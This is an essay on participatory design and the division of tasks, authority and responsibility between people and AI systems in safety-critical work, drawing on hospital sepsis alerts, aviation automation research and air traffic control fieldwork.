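# Participatory design of roles and governance for human-AI teams in safety-critical work

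## Who decides what people and machines do in safety-critical work?

Participatory design gives the people affected by a system a share in the decisions about it. In safety-critical work, where an error or failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage, those decisions cover which tasks an AI system does, which tasks people keep, who can overrule whom and who answers for a failure. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) lists aviation, energy, healthcare, transport, construction and space among the industries where such work is done. Employers, manufacturers and regulators have usually made these decisions among themselves. Trade unions and sympathetic researchers began to challenge that in the 1970s.

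Many hospitals, for example, run software that scans patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. When the software flags a patient, the next step is often a blood test. Someone has to decide whether the software may order that test itself or a nurse must confirm it first.

Some hospital software orders tests itself, while other software only advises staff or shares the assessment with them. The review *Blood-borne virus testing in European emergency departments* describes a model, begun in the United States and now used in Spain and Portugal, in which an algorithm in the health record identifies patients eligible for a virus test and places the order. Elsewhere the software only prompts clinicians. *Hepatitis C Virus Reflex Testing Protocol in an Emergency Department* reports 10,812 prompts to test for hepatitis C over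 ten months, of which 6,702 (62%) led to an order; the totals don't show whether clinicians had good reasons for not ordering the other tests. At the University of California San Diego, a sepsis model alerts nurses, who review the values with a physician before anyone decides on treatment, according to CLN, a laboratory medicine magazine. HealthLeaders describes a hospital team that replaced its sepsis alerts with two questions for the nurse, about the patient's mental state and whether the nurse's own expertise suggests infection. After the nurse answers, the record system analyzes the remaining clinical data.

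In 2023, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal about an alert that flagged one of her patients as septic. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she needed a physician's approval to override it and could be disciplined if she was wrong. She drew the blood, at some risk of infection and extra cost to the patient, and the test came back negative. The hospital, however, told the newspaper that the steps after an alert are recommendations, that a nurse with strong doubts should use her judgment and contact the physician, and that nobody is disciplined for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care.

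### Task, authority and responsibility

A person's or machine's role in the work consists of tasks, authority and responsibility. The task in this case was drawing the blood. Authority is the power to decide or act, here to order the test or cancel it. Responsibility is being answerable for the result. Nobody disputed that the task was Beebe's. She believed that a physician had the authority to cancel the test, while she would answer for a wrong cancellation, but the hospital held that she had more authority than she thought. The patient had no part in any of this, but was the one whose blood was drawn.

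Other nurses report similar limits. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the union has a stake in the issue and the group includes only about 250 nurses.

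A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system whose actions depend on each other in pursuit of a shared task. The nurse and the sepsis software are a team because the software relies on staff to enter vital signs and results, and the nurse's next half hour depends on which patients it flags. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) similarly accepts an AI system as a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently. The committee adds that the word "teammate" does not imply humanness. "Responsibilities" here must mean duties, not accountability, which always falls to people or organisations because a hospital can discipline a nurse and a court can hold a manufacturer liable, but neither can do anything comparable to a program.

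Function allocation is the design decision about which tasks go to people, which go to machines and which they share. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), start by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. Designers can rarely answer yes to both, so they usually have to divide the work. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, insist that designers should make this division deliberately. Dividing a job also creates more work, because the people and machines that share it have to coordinate.

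A sensible division of tasks also has to account for who is responsible for the outcomes. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, studied cases where one party has authority for an activity, which they define narrowly as the requirement to execute it, and another is responsible for its outcome. The responsible party then has to find out what the other is doing, monitor it and perhaps step in. They simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller, and combined five ways of dividing authority between the crews and the controller with five ways of dividing responsibility. The program added a monitoring action whenever one party performed an action for which another was responsible. The total load on each party depended more on who held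 responsibility than on who held authority.

The simulated crews and controller never erred or responded late, so any overload came from the allocation itself, and better training would not have prevented it. The size of the effect in real life is less certain because the program assumed that the responsible party checks every action. The lesson still applies to a hospital ward, where software that orders tests by itself saves the nurse a few clicks, but if she still answers for the patient, she now has to check orders she did not place. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) gives the airline cockpit as a well-studied case of the same mismatch, since the crew stays responsible for the flight while the autopilot has significant authority over the aircraft's path. As one remedy, *Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* proposes that designers mark, alongside the tasks,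 the points where someone or something has a choice of action and the points where someone considers the consequences.

### When each part of a role becomes fixed

People assign roles over time. The table below follows a sepsis alert through the life of the system. The table's last two columns describe a common pattern, but many projects depart from it.

| Step | What becomes fixed | Who usually decides | Who is usually absent |
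|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether software should look for sepsis at all, and whether it advises or acts | Hospital executives and the vendor | Nurses, patients |
| Requirements | How many false alarms are acceptable, and who may order or refuse a test | Managers, senior physicians, the vendor's analysts | Bedside nurses, laboratory staff, patients |
| Design | What the screen shows, which orders it fills in beforehand, how many steps an override takes | Engineers and interface designers | Night and temporary staff, patients |
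| Testing | Which failures count, and on which wards the team looks for them | The vendor and the hospital's data team | Patients, and staff of wards unlike the test site |
| Approval | Who accepts the risk, and on what conditions | A hospital committee or a regulator | Nurses or patients with the power to refuse |
| Operation | What happens in practice to a nurse who overrides | Ward managers and physicians | The engineers who built the system, patients |

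People can be left out of the concept step by oversight. In the 2026 Scientific American article *AI enters the exam room*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, recalls that he first staffed his data-science team with doctors and no nurses, until the chief nursing officer objected. He thinks hospitals leave nurses out of such projects "all the time". *Function allocation in complex systems* argues that the division of work should concern the people who commission and sponsor a system as well as those who design and use it. That makes sense, because a hospital that has bought an alerting product has already settled part of that division before any engineer designs a screen.

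Requirements depend a good deal on local custom. At the emergency department in *Reducing Unwarranted Variation in Emergency Department Laboratory Test Ordering*, nurses placed most laboratory orders at triage under a locally written guideline, and had more autonomy than nurses in other hospitals. Nurses there would have discretion over how to respond to an alert that nurses elsewhere would only pass on as an instruction.

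Design then shifts authority in ways that no policy document records. British emergency departments, for example, have linked virus tests to routine blood orders, so that the test is on the form unless somebody removes it. The clinician keeps the formal power to decide, but the default has a large effect on who is tested. In the European review of virus testing, studies that changed the record system this way reached 52.1% to 88.9% of patients, generally more than programmes that relied on staff to start the test. Ijtsma and colleagues warn that a poor allocation of work becomes entrenched once engineers have built the automation and interfaces around it. Yet operators, the people who do the work with the system, tend to be absent at this stage. Bach and colleagues state that developers rarely include users, and usually work in isolation from them and even from interface designers.

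Formal procedures do not necessarily correct this. Human factors engineering, which designs and tests systems to fit human abilities and limits, has a nine-level scale for how ready a design is for human use. Dickerson's *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a slide presentation of the nuclear commission's review, reproduces the scale. At level 6, the design has "fully matured" through prototypes and high-fidelity simulations. The scale first mentions "representative users" at level 7, when the team tests the design in its operational environment. On the wording alone, a project could therefore reach level 6 without involving any nurses or pilots from the site. Good projects involve operators earlier, often through human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real operators work with a simulated system in realistic scenarios.

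Approval varies most between industries. In nuclear power, the manufacturer typically makes the first proposal. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries made its proposal for a reactor it wanted to build in the United States in its *Functional Requirements Analysis and Function Allocation Implementation Plan*. The American regulator reviews such plans as one of twelve elements of human factors, and ONR, the British nuclear regulator, wants the division of safety actions between humans and equipment "substantiated". A regulator can turn its review into a hold point, a stage that a project may not pass until a named party approves. American hospitals have no such single gatekeeper for AI and often have to validate tools themselves, according to Scientific American.

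Some parts of a person's role are settled only once the system is in use. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was caring for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and feared that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it might end up in her lungs. He refused, and the charge nurse insisted. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital describes its AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgment, and the designers may well have meant the flag as advice. But Hart received it as an order, and his authority to refuse depended on a physician happening to overhear.

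### Where participatory design came from

The idea that workers should help to shape their technology draws heavily on research in British coal mines. In 1951 Eric Trist of the Tavistock Institute in London and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of the mechanised "longwall" method of cutting coal. Previously, small groups of miners had organised themselves and done the whole job. The new method divided the work among large shifts in which each man did one operation, and it led to friction between shifts, absence and disappointing output. Trist and his colleagues concluded that whoever installs machinery also designs a social organisation, whether or not they mean to, and ought to design the two together. They called the combination a sociotechnical system. Researchers in this tradition still acted as advisers, and how much power the workers had was a secondary concern.

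The question of who decides became the main concern in Norway. In the early 1970s Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist and co-inventor of the programming language Simula, worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union on the planning and control systems that employers were bringing into factories. Nygaard and the union came to define the project's results as whatever local union branches did with what they learned, rather than the usual expert report. Members therefore formed groups at their own plants, studied the systems and drew up demands. Within a few years, unions and employers reached agreements about the introduction of computers.

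The metalworkers had mostly been responding to systems that management had chosen. The UTOPIA project instead tried to design a better system, for typographers whose craft of making up newspaper pages was moving to the screen. Swedish and Danish researchers ran it with the Nordic graphic workers' unions from 1981. Technical specifications meant little to the typographers, and the researchers knew little about page make-up, so they built mock-ups out of cardboard and plywood. The typographers acted out laying out a page while everyone watched for problems. The software had little commercial success, but the use of mock-ups and the practice of learning from each other continued after it.

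That history still separates participatory design from related approaches. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) compare nine traditions of involving people in design, policy and research. They note that "co-design" uses similar methods but typically lacks participatory design's explicitly political element.

### Two arguments for participation

Delgado and colleagues describe two kinds of motives for participation. The normative motive is that including the people a technology may affect is the right thing to do. The instrumental motive is that participation leads to better outcomes, which can mean a system that serves people's needs or one that brings its designers profit and legitimacy.

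The normative argument for participation in safety-critical work is that people who may be harmed by a decision should be able to influence the rules that govern it. A nurse may lose her job over an override, and a patient may get an infection from a needle, so both have a claim, even if they have nothing useful to say about software. The argument is weak because it sets no obvious limit on who has a claim. A patient in the next bed whose care is delayed also has a stake, as does whoever pays for the tests, and their interests conflict.

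The instrumental argument rests mainly on what operators know. Procedures set out "work as described", the steps their writers expect, which can differ from "work as done", what people actually do when, for example, two colleagues are off sick and a patient fits no category. French-speaking ergonomists were already distinguishing the prescribed task from the real activity in the 1950s. A "work to rule", a protest in which staff follow every regulation to the letter and the service slows drastically, shows how wide the gap can be.

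Of 659 children in Qatar who had a sepsis alert at admission, 80.3% had blood cultures taken, 19.7% had a lactate test and 8.2% were formally managed as sepsis cases, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*. Staff evidently did not start the whole protocol for every alert. They may have been sensibly discounting false alarms, or they may have missed things. The percentages alone cannot settle this, but the people who were there could help to explain it. Staff can also describe problems that a flowchart leaves out. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and says that having to assess each one at the bedside takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. His employer says that it tests its tools rigorously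 and monitors them continuously.

Operators' knowledge is also limited, because they know the present job and a new system will change it. Emmanouilidis, Zotelli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Co-creation Design Patterns for Human-AI Teaming in Manufacturing and Multi-Domain Decision-Making* that isolated input from designers, developers and operators is not enough, and that a wider group should identify decisions and their risks together.

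The two arguments often favour including the same people, but not always. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether the alert may order the blood test. If it wants knowledge, it should invite triage nurses, the staff who draw the blood and the laboratory technicians who will receive twice as many samples. It might also invite a nurse who retired last year and knows the work. If it wants to honour claims, it has to include patients, even some who could not tell a lactate test from a blood count, because their blood will be drawn and in some countries they will be billed for the test. This second argument gives no reason to invite the retired nurse, because the decision will not affect her work.

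A real team shows which argument tends to prevail. At the university hospital in Ferrara, Italy, triage nurses ordered blood tests before a physician had seen the patient, following an algorithm that the physicians had made. *Diagnostic anticipation to reduce emergency department length of stay* names the people who defined the procedure: the hospital's risk manager, emergency physicians and nurses, laboratory physicians and IT technicians. It is a sensible list of people who know things, and it has no patient on it. (Patients can know things too, of course. Someone with a chronic illness may recognise a false alarm sooner than the staff do.)

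### From being informed to holding a veto

People can take part in a decision without having any power over it. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban renewal programmes, described eight levels of participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing people under the name of participation. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but cannot make sure that anyone acts on their views. On the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, citizens can bargain with officials, outvote them or run the programme themselves. She placed the citizens' veto under delegated power.

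Arnstein was writing about poor neighbourhoods and city halls, and she admitted that her ladder of participation might need 150 rungs to describe the real world. A shorter scale is enough for a ward or a control room. Staff are informed when the hospital tells them, a week before the launch, that the alert will now order tests. They are consulted when the decision-maker hears their views but remains free to ignore them. In co-decision, the participants must agree, so the alert cannot order anything until, say, the nurses' representatives and management have settled the terms together. A veto alone gives its holder strong protection against a bad system but no part in designing a better one.

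Beebe's hospital, UC Davis Health, consulted nurses before it introduced the BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. The device is a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe was also a union representative, and the union's contract allowed her to request a formal discussion before the launch. She and her colleagues asked how quickly they would have to respond to alerts and how the device would work on different body types. When they were told that it could help detect haemorrhagic strokes early, Beebe objected that the sensor did not measure the first signs of such a stroke, such as slurred speech or difficulty rousing the patient. By her account, the managers had few clear answers, and the pilot went ahead. After about a year, the hospital dropped the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The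 nurses' doubts look well founded in hindsight, though nothing in the story shows that the discussion led to the hospital's decision.

People's influence depends on which questions are under discussion as well as on their place on the scale. Delgado and colleagues treat the question as a separate dimension, and critics they cite use the term "pseudo-participation" when people only choose among options that others drew up. Nurses who can veto the wording of an alert may have less influence on their work than nurses the hospital consults early about whether an alert should ever place an order.

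Most AI projects that call themselves participatory give participants little power over the key design decisions. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that used the label and interviewed 12 of their authors. They found that most of the projects only consulted people about particular settings of a system. The interviewees often wanted to give participants more power, but said they lacked the time and resources. The sample covers AI research in general and provides little direct evidence about cockpits or reactors, where regulators and unions can affect how much power participants have. But these researchers chose to describe their work as participatory, so ordinary AI development is unlikely to give people more say.

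## How can work be divided between people and an AI system?

Most methods for dividing work between people and machines go back to a list from 1951 or to an objection to it. The list appeared in a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts for the US National Research Council, and had eleven statements about what people and machines each did better. People surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, performing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and calculating, and doing many things at once.

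Taken literally, the Fitts list gives each function to whichever party does it better. In air traffic control, a computer would work out when two flight paths will cross, and a controller would decide what to do about a pilot who sounds confused. The list is easy to understand and gives an answer, which helps explain why it has lasted. According to a 1997 review cited in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), practitioners used the list more than any other technique.

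Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected this way of thinking. (MABA-MABA, "men are better at, machines are better at", is the list's nickname.) They argue that automation transforms the whole job and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, whereas a designer who relies on the list assumes that a machine can take over one part and leave the rest as it was. An autopilot, for instance, takes over the steering, but the pilot now has to program it, keep track of which mode it is in and notice when it goes wrong. The pilot also gets less practice at flying by hand, a skill needed when the autopilot fails. A designer who only compared how well people and machines steer would miss these changes. Dekker and Woods therefore want designers to ask how people and machines can "get along together".

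De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory of which functions engineers automate. It does fairly well by that standard because it is simple, it covers many kinds of work, and most real systems give routine tasks to machines and leave diagnosis and planning to people. But predicting what engineers will automate does not show whether they should automate it, which an airline or a hospital needs to know. De Winter and Dodou make a stronger case against the list's critics, whose advice to make automation a good team player does not help anyone decide whether to automate a particular function and is so general that researchers can hardly test it.

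Alongside its list, the 1951 report advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. It warned that a pilot who relied on the autopilot might lose some of his skill, and it recommended that people have active roles. Fitts himself later called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Some entries are also out of date. No machine could reason inductively in 1951, but de Winter and Dodou acknowledged in 2011 that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

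### Stages and levels of automation

The Fitts list assigns each function to either a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of ten levels, from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything and ignoring the person. Many disputes about AI concern the middle of this scale. At one level the computer acts only if the person approves, at the next it acts unless the person objects in time, and at the one after that it acts first and then informs the person.

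A single scale describes some systems badly, because they fully automate one part of a job and leave another entirely to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. The sepsis software in San Diego and the virus-testing software in Spanish hospitals both automate the first two stages, but only the virus-testing software automates the last two.

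To use the model, designers pick a provisional level of automation for each stage and ask how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to trust the machine too much, and skills. They then adjust the levels based on how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Predicting how a division of work will affect the operator is the hard part. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher David Kaber, complain of a "frustrating discrepancy" between what the models predict and what people observe in real life. They agree with Kaber that the results probably depend on more than how a person processes information, and that researchers should also study teamwork and trust. They also recall that Fitts and his co-authors called for a research programme to collect data on human performance. Almost 35 years later, a review found function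 allocation methods hard to apply, in part because the methods relied on such data being available.

### Methods that start from teamwork

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, distinguish taskwork, the original job, from teamwork, the coordination needed to share that job. Suppose a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch by hand while an automatic throttle controls its speed. Raising the nose slows the aircraft, so the throttle adds power, which disturbs the pitch, and the pilot corrects again. Each may perform its own function well and still disrupt the other's. Designers can see some of these problems only in detailed simulations or real operations.

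*Requirements for effective function allocation* starts with the Fitts question, because each party must be capable of each function it receives. Each must also be able to perform all its functions together, including the teamwork. For example, a nurse may be able to assess any one alert but not twelve in an hour while looking after her patients.

In *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), Pritchett, Kim and Feigh developed eight groups of measures for comparing allocations. The table below explains them with aviation examples.

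| Issue | What researchers can count, time or compare |
|---|---|
| Workload | The person's actions, how long they take, and periods when they exceed the person's capacity |
| Incoherent roles | The share of functions that belong entirely to one party, and moments when two parties try to set the same value |
| Mismatch between responsibility and authority | Functions that one party performs and another answers for, and the extra monitoring that follows |
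| Interruptions | How often the automation breaks into a checklist or briefing |
| Automation beyond its limits | How long the automation runs outside its intended conditions or misses its targets |
| Restrictions on how people adapt | How the division works when the person plans ahead and when the person merely reacts |
| Unstable work environment | How hard it is for the person to anticipate the next task |
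| Mission performance | Engine thrust, time to landing, and air traffic restrictions that the aircraft breaks |

Johnson's report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, describes how a team at Georgia Tech tried out these measures on a simulated airliner descending to land. The team compared four ways of dividing the work between the pilot and the automation. In the most automated one, which no airline used at the time, air traffic instructions went straight into the flight computer and the pilot confirmed them. In the least automated one, the pilot dialled in each target for heading, altitude and speed, and the autopilot followed it.

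Automation changed the pilot's work more than it reduced it. The number of actions did not differ significantly between the most and least automated allocations. The actions took about a third less time in the most automated allocation than in a mixed one, but no other pair of allocations differed significantly in total time. Much of the pilot's work in the highly automated allocations was monitoring. When the researchers limited how many tasks the pilot could handle at once, the pilot mainly dropped monitoring, especially in the highly automated allocations. This was partly because the researchers had usually assigned monitoring a lower priority than other actions. That assumption is plausible for a busy pilot, though, so the pilot may stop monitoring in the designs where it is most needed.

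The team also counted mismatches between authority and responsibility. There were three in the most automated allocation, and two, one and none in the next three. Each mismatch meant the responsible party had to do extra monitoring, as in the simulated approaches to Schiphol.

The count depends on who is considered responsible. In all four allocations the automation controlled heading, vertical speed and airspeed, and the researchers assumed it was also responsible for these functions because it could be certified for them. Pritchett has since described a stricter rule, in a talk covered by Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). Under US regulations, she said, the pilot in command can delegate authority to the automation but not responsibility for a safe outcome. Counting by that rule adds three mismatches to each allocation,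 for totals of six, five, four and three. The order stays the same, but even the mostly manual design no longer has a perfect match.

The score for coherent roles has a similar weakness. Johnson notes that its absolute values depend on how the modeller breaks the work into functions. In the mostly manual allocation, 16 of the model's 21 functions belonged entirely to the pilot or to the automation, compared with 14 in the most automated one. Comparisons between allocations are more trustworthy than the absolute values, as long as all the allocations are scored with the same model.

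The measures can also conflict. An allocation may save fuel but make the pilot's next task harder to predict, and the method has no formula for deciding which matters more.

### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson (not the Johnson of the NASA report) and his colleagues developed interdependence analysis in *Coactive Design* (2014). Designers list the functions in a table and ask, for each one, who could perform it and who could support the performer. Baber, Waterson and colleagues explain the colours used in the table's cells in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024). For a performer, green means it can do the function without help, yellow means it can do the function but not with complete reliability, orange means it can do some of the function but needs support, and red means it cannot do the function at all. For a supporter, green means its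 help would make the work more efficient, yellow means its help would make the work more reliable, orange means the performer cannot do without its help, and red means it cannot help.

In this method, a yellow or orange cell leads to further questions about what the two parties need from each other, whereas a Fitts list only identifies the better performer. Matthew Johnson and his colleagues group these needs into three kinds. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does. A sepsis alert that shows only a red flag has poor observability, because the nurse cannot see which values triggered it. It also has poor directability if she cannot tell the software that the patient has leukaemia.

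Roth, Sushereba, Militello and colleagues (2019), in *Function allocation considerations in the era of human autonomy teaming*, reviewed the available methods and found that most documented projects had used only one. They recommend combining four activities: analysing the demands of the work, exploring different ways to distribute it, examining how people and machines depend on each other in routine and unexpected conditions, and weighing the options against one another. Accident reports alone are not enough for analysing the demands of the work. Pritchett says that roughly 20% of normal commercial flights have a technical malfunction, which the pilots usually handle smoothly. A designer who studied only accidents would miss most of this work and might not assign it to anyone.

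### AI whose abilities change

All these methods require some idea of what the machine can do, and an AI system's abilities can change while it is in use. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, observes that the technology has changed substantially since the Fitts list and that the methods have changed with it. An AI system can change much faster. Its developer may update it next month, and the new version may be better at most of the job but worse at a part that nobody tested.

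One response is to let the allocation change as well. Baber and colleagues suggest that team members keep scores of how much they trust each other, based on capability, predictability and integrity. By integrity they mean keeping within the team's goals and its legal and ethical limits. If the others had lost trust in the most capable member, a function might go to the next most capable. The researchers tested this in a simulation where four software agents explored a maze. The simulation involved no people, and the researchers chose the ability scores themselves, so it provides little evidence about whether a control room crew could keep track of roles that shift in this way.

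People's capacity also varies, even within a shift. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes work on machines that estimate an operator's mental workload from physiological and behavioural data and adjust their help to match. That could relieve an overloaded operator, but it could also leave operators unsure which tasks are theirs at a bad moment. The NASA report mentions a middle course, in which designers settle a small set of allocations in advance and the team switches between them as the situation requires. Operators could at least learn and practise each allocation.

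Changing roles also complicate responsibility. Baber and colleagues suggest that when a mission fails because a person relied too much on automation, both the failure and the accountability for it are shared. This is hard to reconcile with the aviation rule Pritchett describes, under which the pilot in command remains responsible however much the automation does. Until the law changes, the pilot will be responsible for more of the machine's work as it takes on more functions.

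Pritchett wants automation to do more to make this tolerable. According to Aerospace America, she said it should announce what it is doing and why, recognise when it is reaching its limits and ask for help. She said most current systems cannot recognise their limits. She also wants a system that learns to explain its new strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp quickly. These are demands for observability and predictability.

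The division of work can shift even if nobody formally changes it. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (Chirgwin, 2026) lists degraded human decision authority among the risks that high-risk industries tend to overlook when they introduce intelligent systems. People could lose authority just because the AI improves. If it has been right 500 times in a row, the operator who still formally decides may find it hard to justify overruling it.

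### An illustration: new routes around a storm

The following example is an illustration, and I have invented its numbers. A line of thunderstorms closes part of the airspace, and twelve aircraft need new routes. An AI system proposes all twelve at once. The controller on duty needs 40 seconds to check a route properly, and she answers for keeping the aircraft apart whatever the AI does. The air traffic service is considering three allocations:

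- **Approve:** no route goes to an aircraft until the controller approves it.
- **Veto:** each route goes out after two minutes unless the controller stops it.
- **Inform:** the AI sends all the routes immediately and shows the controller what it has sent.

In all three, the AI gathers and analyses the information. They differ in who chooses a route and who sends it.

Following Roth and colleagues, the designers would first look at what else a controller does in a storm. If she is also talking to crews about turbulence and arranging handovers with the next sector, 40 seconds per route is optimistic. They would then examine how she and the AI depend on each other. The AI can find a way around the storm, but it gets a yellow cell as performer because its weather data may be several minutes old. The controller gets a yellow cell as supporter because crews have just told her where the air is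 rough.

That analysis leads to three design requirements. The screen should show the age of the weather data, and a proposal should not change while she is reading it. She should be able to tell the AI to keep all twelve aircraft south of a certain line, instead of rejecting unsuitable routes one at a time. If a single instruction could replace several checks, all three allocations would look better than they do in the table.

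| | Approve | Veto | Inform | Measurement or judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Twelve checks, taking 8 minutes | Time for three checks, then monitoring of nine unchecked routes | No checks beforehand, monitoring of all twelve routes | Researchers can measure the load; an acceptable load is partly a judgment |
| Time to detect an error | Before the aircraft turns, if she really checks | Before the turn for three aircraft, probably after it for nine | Probably after the turn for all twelve | Researchers can measure it |
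| Ability to intervene | She withholds approval | She stops a route within two minutes, or has to issue a new one | She has to issue a new route to an aircraft that may already be turning | Researchers can measure how often she succeeds; how often is enough is a judgment |
| Match between authority and responsibility | She decides and she answers | She has authority over twelve routes but time to use it on three | The AI decides and she answers | Designers can count mismatches; who ought to answer is a judgment |
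| Longest wait for a new route | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | Almost none | Researchers can measure it; how much delay to accept is a judgment |

Researchers could test much of this table by planting errors in a few hundred proposed routes and having working controllers handle them in a human-in-the-loop simulation. They would record how many errors the controllers caught, how long that took and whether they could still keep the aircraft apart. The results might contradict the table. For example, controllers who have approved hundreds of good routes may stop reading them, which would make "approve" little different from "inform". The measurements would go out of date when the developer changed the AI, since a new version might make fewer errors or ones that are harder to spot.

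Suppose controllers in the simulation catch 19 of every 20 planted errors under "approve" and 14 under "veto". But under "approve" the last aircraft waits up to six minutes longer for its new route, and it may be flying towards the storm while it waits. Although researchers could estimate some of that risk, they could not calculate whether catching five more errors in 20 is worth the added delay, fuel and missed connections.

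Preparing controllers to take over if the AI fails raises a similar question. The service might use "approve" even on quiet days so that controllers stay in practice and know the traffic. Airlines and passengers would then face a small delay every day to prepare for an emergency that might happen once in several years. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is worthwhile, and better data would narrow the disagreement but not end it.

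The judgment about responsibility is perhaps the most awkward. If two of the nine unchecked routes bring aircraft too close together under "veto", an investigator could point out that the controller had the authority to stop both. The controller could reply that nobody could have checked twelve routes in two minutes. The service could give her more time, assign her fewer aircraft or accept responsibility for the unchecked routes itself, but each option has a drawback for somebody.

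The people affected can take part in making these judgments and in setting the numbers. Controllers can say whether 40 seconds is realistic, and they have a personal stake because investigators would question them first in an inquiry. Flight crews have to fly the routes and may have good reason to refuse one. Airlines pay for the fuel, and passengers face the delay and the danger. If an engineer sets the veto period at two minutes without consulting these groups, the engineer decides how much risk and delay they will bear.

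## How do designers draw on what operators know?

If an engineer asks an air traffic controller whether she can check a new route in 40 seconds, the controller will probably have to guess, because few people time themselves at work. Her managers might guess worse. Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* describes a visit in the 1990s to Amsterdam's approach control centre, where her host said that controllers "never write on strips anymore". (A flight strip is a slip of paper showing one aircraft's flight plan, which controllers mark as they give instructions.) The host let her take about 50 used strips, and 80% had handwriting on them.

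Designers therefore need several ways to find out what operators know and do. The table lists five methods in the order a project would normally use them.

| Method | Input | Steps | Product | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation and critical-incident interviews | Access to the workplace on good and bad days, and people who have been through a dangerous event | Watch and record the work, ask about single events, show the findings to the operators | A description of the work as people do it | Observers come on quiet days, and interviewees tidy up their stories |
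| Scenario workshop | Real episodes from the fieldwork and a proposed division of work | Engineers and operators go through an episode step by step and ask who knows what and who acts | Agreed scenarios, requirements and open questions | People discuss the system as its designers hope it will work |
| Paper or acted-out prototype | A scenario and cheap materials | Operators act out the task while somebody plays the computer, then the team changes the prototype and repeats | A few ideas worth building and reasons for dropping the rest | The person playing the computer has more sense than the software will have |
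| Human-in-the-loop simulation | A working prototype, easy and hard scenarios, and measures chosen beforehand | Operators practise, then work with and without the system while researchers vary the load and plant failures | Errors, response times, workload and comments | Participants expect trouble, and only the kinds that the team thought of occur |
| Issue log | Every problem from the earlier steps | The team rates each issue, gives it an owner, records a decision with its reason, and tests again | A record that outsiders can check | The team closes hard issues by promising more training |

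### Watching the work and asking about incidents

The French national research centre for air traffic control had asked Mackay how to help controllers move from paper strips to "more modern" computer systems. She and her colleagues began by spending four months with one team at Athis-Mons, near Paris, a centre that handled high-altitude traffic over about a fifth of France. The team had four senior controllers, six qualified ones and five students, and the researchers followed its schedule, including nights and weekends. They watched and talked for six weeks before they started filming, and ended up with detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work, almost 50 of them on video. They analysed ten sessions closely and checked their interpretations by showing the controllers edited clips.

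Controllers used the placement of a strip to communicate, while engineers at the research centre had thought of strips as containers for information. A planning controller with a problem for the radar controller beside her could leave the strip at the edge of his view, lay it on top of his board, or lean over and insert it herself, depending on its urgency. He could take it in without breaking off his conversation with a pilot. Controllers also checked every aircraft in turn, first on the radar and then on the strips, even when they had only one or two. Several distrusted tools that would remove this routine from busy periods, because they thought it kept them alert in quiet ones.

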